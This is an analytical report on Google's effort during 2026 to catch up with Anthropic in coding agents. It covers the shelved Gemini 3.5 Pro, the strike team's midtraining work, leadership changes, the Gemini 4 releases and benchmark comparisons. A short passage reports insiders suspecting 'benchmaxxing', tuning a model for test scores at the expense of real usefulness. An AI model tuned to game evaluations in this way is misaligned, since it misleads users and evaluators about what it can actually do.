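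The Wall Street Journal reported a further reason, according to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). Google rejected candidate versions of Pro because they weren't enough of an improvement on Flash. A large model costs more to run, so customers will pay for it only if it is clearly better, and the small models were improving quickly. Pro appeared in July on Arena, a website where people compare models, but a user managed only one test before it disappeared half an hour later, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026).

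Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. Its website still listed the model as "coming soon" at the start of September. At the end of that month, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company no longer planned to release it (Geo News, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, 2026).

Because of the cancellation, February's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the newest large Google model available to outside programmers for more than seven months, and it was officially a preview. *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* describes a developer asking on the forum Hacker News in mid-September whether Google had killed its "enterprise workhorse model".

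### The strike team's new job

Google reorganised the strike team around the start of July, soon after the disappointing data update. According to The Information, it gave the short-term group a formal structure and asked it to change how the company trained its models to improve coding and other abilities, such as making presentations. The team also reportedly began working on midtraining, the stage between learning from broad text and practising on tasks.

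Assigning presentations to a coding team made some sense, because agents need many of the same skills for office work as for coding, and Anthropic and OpenAI were already extending their coding tools to office work. The risk was that a team formed because Google lagged in one area would now have to work on several.

Midtraining matters for agents because a model that almost never succeeds learns little from practice. Suppose a lab lets a model attempt a hard job 64 times and rewards the attempts that pass the tests. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has only a 6% chance of passing at least once, so it usually learns nothing. If midtraining on records of similar jobs raises its success rate to one in 50, that chance rises to 73%. Midtraining is also a good time to get a model used to very long inputs, such as the record of a session with hundreds of actions.

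Changing midtraining is a slower fix than changing post-training, because the lab then has to redo the practice stage, but several later models can benefit from one round of midtraining. According to Nolan, Google was claiming by the beginning of August to have begun training Gemini 4. A change made in July could plausibly have reached that model, though it is unclear whether the team's work did. The new job suited Borgeaud, since midtraining is much closer than post-training to the pre-training he used to run.

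### Departures and the August reshuffle

In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper to Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. People gave frustration at being behind as one reason for leaving, so the lag was driving away some of those who might have helped Google catch up. One engineer told Nolan that the company was offering some staff big retention bonuses.

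On 5 August Pichai announced that Kavukcuoglu would run Google DeepMind and report directly to him. Hassabis became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports that Dean left after 27 years to start a company in which Google is investing. Oriol Vinyals left with him. Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's original technical co-leads, so Google had lost three people who had led the project in about two months.

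Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff the next day that daily work would stay the same and that Kavukcuoglu would remain in charge of Gemini. The most practical effect of his appointment may have been on the allocation of chips. One of Cai's sources said senior people in the cloud division expected it to ease their quarrels with the lab over who got them.

Outside opinion of Google was now near its lowest point. Two days after the reshuffle, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) described the lab's long-term failure as a short-term gain for Google Cloud in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, noted that Google ranked eighth among AI labs on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Meta, xAI and the best Chinese labs. Google rose to first place within three months.

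### Small models that worked harder

The first signs of recovery came from the Flash series. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in mid-August and said it put "more effort into multi-step planning and tool calls" and adapted better to roadblocks, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026). Agentic execution requires these abilities, but Google was describing its own product.

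Better evidence followed on 2 September with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It passed about 74% of runs on DeepSWE, which tests whether an agent can turn a short request into a working change to an existing project. Claude Opus 5 scored the same, within the margin of error. A task cost $2.36 on average with the Google model and $11.84 with Opus. The Google model took more steps and produced more text, but its price per token was far lower.

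3.8 Flash ranked only tenth on Artificial Analysis's general index. Meta's chief AI officer, whose own new model had just passed all of Google's, wrote "gemini who?" on X. But 3.8 Flash matched Opus 5 on a coding test, very likely because Google had worked on coding in particular or because the test happened to suit the model.

Google's engineers weren't convinced the problem was solved, and in the same month the company gave them all access to the much more expensive Opus 5. One benchmark of changes to existing code may be too narrow to explain which tool people prefer.

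### Gemini 4

On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a model larger than its earlier Pro versions. At first only Google staff and selected cybersecurity partners could use it. A spokesperson called it comparable to OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus on key coding tests, but Google's own figures showed it behind on two of the four coding benchmarks the company published.

Some of the staff who tried Argon told Bloomberg that it did well on benchmarks but disappointed in real use. According to the summary in *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026), they said it had trouble with some coding tasks, especially designing user interfaces. Two insiders suspected "benchmaxxing", which means tuning a model for test scores at the expense of usefulness. Google said the claim that Argon underperformed at coding was "inaccurate". By mid-October, Google had released the model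 to developers and businesses worldwide, according to Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

The complaint is worth taking seriously because in the spring, too, some of Google's engineers had preferred Claude Code to a Gemini model that did well on the standard tests.

Google released Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks after Argon. It ranked first on the general index with 59 points, nine more than Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), mostly because of its results in reasoning, knowledge and science. As a coding agent, it ranked second with 59 points, behind Opus 5.5 with 62. Artificial Analysis found this notable because Google had "historically underperformed" at coding. Other rankings also placed Google near the top but not first. On SemiAnalysis's GDPx benchmark, Carbon finished just behind Opus 5.5, at a little over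 $16 a task, according to HelenTech's *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位。1 タスクあたりのコストは 16 ドル強*.

Carbon ranked first, but hardly anyone could use it. Google again gave the model to selected users first, as the headline of Constantin (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, shows. By 18 November, three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic had both overtaken it.

On that day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, this time to the public. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presents it as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks it third on the general index, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. As a coding agent it effectively tied with Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, scoring 59 to their 58, but the average task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61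 with Opus and $15.47 with Fable.

| Date in 2026 | Test | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | SWE-bench Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 54.2% | Claude Opus 4.7, 64.3% |
| September | DeepSWE v1.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 74% | Claude Opus 5, about 74% |
| 28 October | Coding Agent Index | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 62 |
| 18 November | Coding Agent Index | Gemini 4 Neon, 59 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 58 each |

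Only comparisons within a row mean much. Even the last two rows use different scales, since Carbon and Opus 5.5 both scored about four points lower in November than in October. Still, Google trailed Anthropic's best public model by ten points on a standard coding test in April and was level on a different test in November.

The November comparison is between products as much as models. Neon ran in Google's Antigravity and the Claude models ran in Claude Code, so Google may have gained some of its points by improving the harness. This matters little to customers, who get both, but it matters a lot for judging whether Gemini itself can now finish long tasks. The low cost per task is also hard to interpret, because Google sets its own token prices and designs its own chips. It could reflect an efficient model or Google's willingness to earn less.

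### Use outside the benchmarks

Developers who tried Neon mostly liked it. Copes (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model*, gave it two small coding tasks, rewriting a commit message and searching a very long text. Neon got everything right, though it used a lot of tokens thinking about the short jobs. Copes also describes tests by another developer, Theo, who had it debug a slow server and diagnose a fault in his own coding app, and who still found some shortcomings. Programmers would really delegate jobs like these, but two enthusiastic testers in the first week are a very small sample.

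Votes from larger numbers of people have their own bias. O’Shei (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores*, reports an analysis of a site where people compare two agents without knowing which is which. Speed influenced the votes almost as much as ability did, because people often voted before the answers had finished. Neon produces 127 tokens a second, nearly three times as many as Carbon. Taking this into account, the analysis projected a rating of 1,066 for Neon and put Opus 5.5 at 1,078, which would mean that Opus wins about 52% of the time. Some of Neon's near-tie would therefore come from answering quickly. (A fast agent really is more useful, only not because it is more often right.)

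There is much less evidence on whether programmers switched to Google's agents. The company told investors in July that businesses and developers were putting about 22 billion tokens a minute through its models, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, but that figure covers every kind of use and predates Gemini 4. GitHub's new Copilot Fusion, which Artificial Analysis tested in the week of Carbon's release, divides coding work between models from Anthropic and OpenAI and uses none from Google. GitHub must have designed it before Carbon existed, so the omission reflects Google's reputation over the summer more than it reflects Neon. Customers who moved their work to Claude in June may take a while to look at Gemini again, even if it now costs half as much.

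### How much credit the memo deserves

Brin was adding pressure to a coding effort that had already started, possibly in part because of him. Shao links the memo and the strike team to the coding gains in 3.8 Flash, and the order of events fits, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had been moving researchers and computing power into coding since the beginning of the year. Gemini's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 11 points between November and February, before the memo. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was better at using tools, came out 29 days after the memo became public, too soon for the memo to have shaped much of its training.

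New leadership explains at most part of Google's improvement. Argon appeared eight weeks after Kavukcuoglu took over the lab, and its training had begun before he did. More importantly, he had already been in charge of Gemini's development for over a year, so he was responsible for the failure of 3.5 Pro as well as the success of Gemini 4. In August he gained the final say on major decisions, which could have helped him get chips or abandon 3.5 Pro sooner. Google's monthly records of chip allocation would settle much of this question.

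More computing power would be a natural explanation for a larger model like Argon, though Google was still telling investors in July that supply was tight. It is a poor explanation for the Flash models. According to the Journal's sources, they improved partly because they need so little computing to modify that several teams could try different approaches at once.

A new generation of models normally improves at coding along with everything else, and Carbon did gain in nearly every area, but 3.8 Flash belonged to the old generation. Carbon also beat Argon by nine points after four weeks, at the same standard price per token and nearly the same cost per task, which suggests that Google had found a better way to train a model of roughly the same size.

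Ordinary leapfrogging is the default explanation. The lead changes hands often, and Google's turn might have come again whatever Brin wrote. Meta and xAI both passed Google that summer, so labs could advance without his memo. If leapfrogging is the whole explanation, Google should fall well behind at coding again as its rivals release new models, as it did after Gemini 3.

But leapfrogging doesn't explain why Google's models improved more at coding than at other tasks. In April, Google was tied for the lead on Artificial Analysis's general index and clearly behind Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. In November, it was third on the general index but level with the best Claude models at coding. Something seems to have helped coding in particular, and the strike team is the obvious candidate.

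The results on office work are another clue. The strike team took on presentations in July. When Carbon came out in October, its largest gain over Argon on Artificial Analysis's test of office work was in presentation. The gain was 293 Elo points, enough for Carbon to win about 84% of comparisons with Argon. Neon then took first place in that category from a Claude model. These are two of the areas the team had been told to improve, but every lab was working on office tasks by then, and tuning Gemini just for the tests would have produced much the same results.

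Two experiments would help. Google could train a smaller copy of Gemini 4 without the strike team's data and see how much worse it codes. Anyone else could run Neon on MirrorCode, which tests every model in the same harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 badly on that test. MirrorCode is closer to what Brin complained about than either index, and a faster model or a better Antigravity would help less on it.

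When Google announced 3.8 Flash, it said the model's development had been "further accelerated" by agents that work in long loops and "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". If so, Google's models had begun to help develop its models, which is close to what Brin had asked for. Google didn't say how much time the loops had saved or how much they had improved performance. In May, it had similarly described two agents that built and played a game as a "self-improvement loop".

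The memo probably made little difference. Claude Code's revenue and the announcement of Mythos would have alarmed Google's leaders without it, and the lab struggled for months after Brin sent it. His power to reassign chips and people probably mattered more than anything he wrote. If the strike team did produce much of the gain in coding, he deserves some of the credit for backing it, but Borgeaud's group deserves more.
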